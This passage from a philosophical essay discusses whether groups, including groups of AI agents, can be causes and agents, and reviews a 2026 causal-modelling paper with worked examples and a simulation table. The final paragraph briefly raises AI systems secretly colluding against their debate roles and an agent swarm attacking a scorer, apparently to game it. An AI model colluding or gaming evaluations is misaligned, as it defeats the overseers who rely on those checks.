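An individualist may reply that brevity has nothing to do with causes. An agent in the naming game says M because its memory contains five successes with M. Given that memory, it would say M whatever the rest of the population was doing, so the convention seems to add no further cause. In the best-known argument of this kind, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim held that if a brain's physical state is enough to produce a movement, it is unclear what a mental state could add.

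This objection applies to agents as well as groups, which is a problem for an individualist. A memory file affects an agent only through the activations it produces. If only the lower level has causal power, then the activations cause what we attribute to the memory, and the electrical states of a chip cause what we attribute to the activations. Someone who wants explanation to stop at the beliefs and goals of agents can't use the objection against groups without also giving up those beliefs and goals as explanations. Someone willing to explain everything by physics can accept this, but she is no longer defending Watkins's position.

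Jackson and Pettit grant most of the objection. They agree that the temperature doesn't hit the glass, but say the temperature is still worth citing because it ensures that something will hit it. Individualists may be able to accept this modest position, since it still holds that only the members directly cause what happens.

List and Peter Menzies go further in a 2009 paper, where they count something as a cause if changing it would change the effect. If we change which partners an agent remembers, it still chooses M, but if we change the convention to Q and let the agent play for a while, it chooses Q. On this view, the convention is a cause of the choice and the list of partners isn't. The individualist can reply that replacing all five remembered letters would also change the choice, and that those letters belong to one agent. This is a good answer for a single choice, but it explains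 less well why all 24 agents have the same letters in memory, which depends on how they met and copied one another.

Watkins also raised a version of the objection, calling human beings the only "moving agents" in history, so that social conditions could never push people about. Dray answers that a social cause may have to act through people's thoughts but is still a cause, since "to cause individuals to cause is still to cause". Watkins agreed that people run into social obstacles, but said that, physical ingredients aside, these consist of other people, with their habits and loyalties. In a group of AI agents, the physical ingredients are hard to set aside, because the message board, the shared files and the counting rule belong to no member and keep their effects after the agents that made them have stopped.

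The objection does establish that a group of agents can act only through its members, so an investigator who blames the group should be able to say which tool calls caused the damage. Most philosophers who defend group-level explanation accept this.

### When a group model is faithful

Until recently, people in this debate had few ways to check whether a particular group behaves as an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as an agent when a model of it as a single, rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does, including after somebody changes its circumstances.

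They start with two causal models. The detailed model has a variable for each member's decision and for everything else that matters. It also represents each member's policy, the rule that it uses to decide. The simple model has fewer variables, one of which stands for the group's decision. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, turns the detailed values into simple ones. The second, ω, turns a change made to the detailed model into a change to the simple one. Let V be the variables of the detailed model and V* those of the simple one. The simple model is faithful if

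P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

for every change y that ω can translate. In words, an investigator can make a change in the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the change and make it in the simple model, and she will get the same probabilities.

The first example comes from a common design in machine learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic aims only to predict accurately. Together they behave as if they were seeking reward, even though neither has that goal.

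An invented pair of travel agents shows how this works. A rater predicts how satisfied travellers will be with each of two airlines, and a chooser picks the airline with the higher prediction. Travellers are satisfied 90% of the time when their flight is punctual and 20% of the time when it is late. The first airline is punctual on 60% of its flights and the second on 90%. An accurate rater gives these scores:

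- first airline: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- second airline: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

The chooser picks the second airline. If the first airline raises its punctuality to 95%, its score becomes 0.865 and the chooser switches to it. A single agent that cared about travellers' satisfaction would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of the corresponding probabilities in their version, so the simple model is faithful.

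The simple model correctly predicts the effects of only some changes. It doesn't include the rater, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the rater's scores. A firm worried about tampering would need the detailed model, even though the pair qualifies as a single agent.

A shared goal isn't enough to justify modeling a group as one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents want exactly the same outcome, but each responds only to what the other is already doing. They can get stuck on the worse of two stable combinations of choices because neither gains by changing its choice alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would pick the better combination, so modeling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction when they get stuck.

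Their largest test is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and asked whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. A neural network learned the translation ω from 1,000 such changes and faced 500 new ones. For comparison, the researchers used a baseline that always predicted the pollution level from before the change:

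| How each country votes | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The members' preferences are fully known throughout, and only the voting method changes. So the table fits the suggestion from the three programs that whether a group can pass for an agent depends more on how it combines its members' views than on how well anyone can inspect the members.

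The good scores are less impressive than they look, though. In the country model, a country's pollution is

q = α/2 − δQ,

where Q is the total pollution of all the countries, δ reflects how much the country minds that total, and α reflects how much it wants to pollute. The network was free to choose α for each country after seeing the changes to every citizen everywhere. For any pollution levels at all, setting α = 2(q + δQ) satisfies the equation exactly. Some translation would therefore have reproduced the results of any voting method without randomness, sensible or not. The scores mainly show that the network could learn a translation from 1,000 examples. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. The first method would pass that test, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a country preference of the same form. The random method probably failed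 largely because the network didn't know which citizen would be drawn.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that no faithful simple model can represent a group of trivial agents as a non-trivial agent. An agent is trivial if its policy never changes, whatever happens around it. They need this category because anything, even a brick, counts as maximising a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. The proof assumes that every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simple model keeps all the detail about the inputs to the group's decision.

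The three voting programs seem to be such a group. Their code would stay the same if airlines started hiding their refund conditions or landing times became unreliable, so on this definition they don't form an agent of any interest. They might still meet List's three conditions, read loosely, because the system represents flights as suitable or unsuitable and buys the suitable ones. Reading the code would not tell us which definition is right. On either definition, it is still true and useful to explain the purchase at the group level by saying that majorities accepted both premises.

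Language-model agents are harder to classify because their weights stay fixed during a run, but their behaviour can change a great deal when they read about a change in their surroundings. A modeller has to decide whether to call that a new policy or the old one with a new input. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework could help check whether AI systems meant to argue against each other are secretly working together, but leave such applications to future work. These checks would require new runs as well as the logs. For example, to find out whether the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was a single agent trying to beat the scorer, someone would have to tell a new swarm that there was no scorer and see whether the attack stopped.
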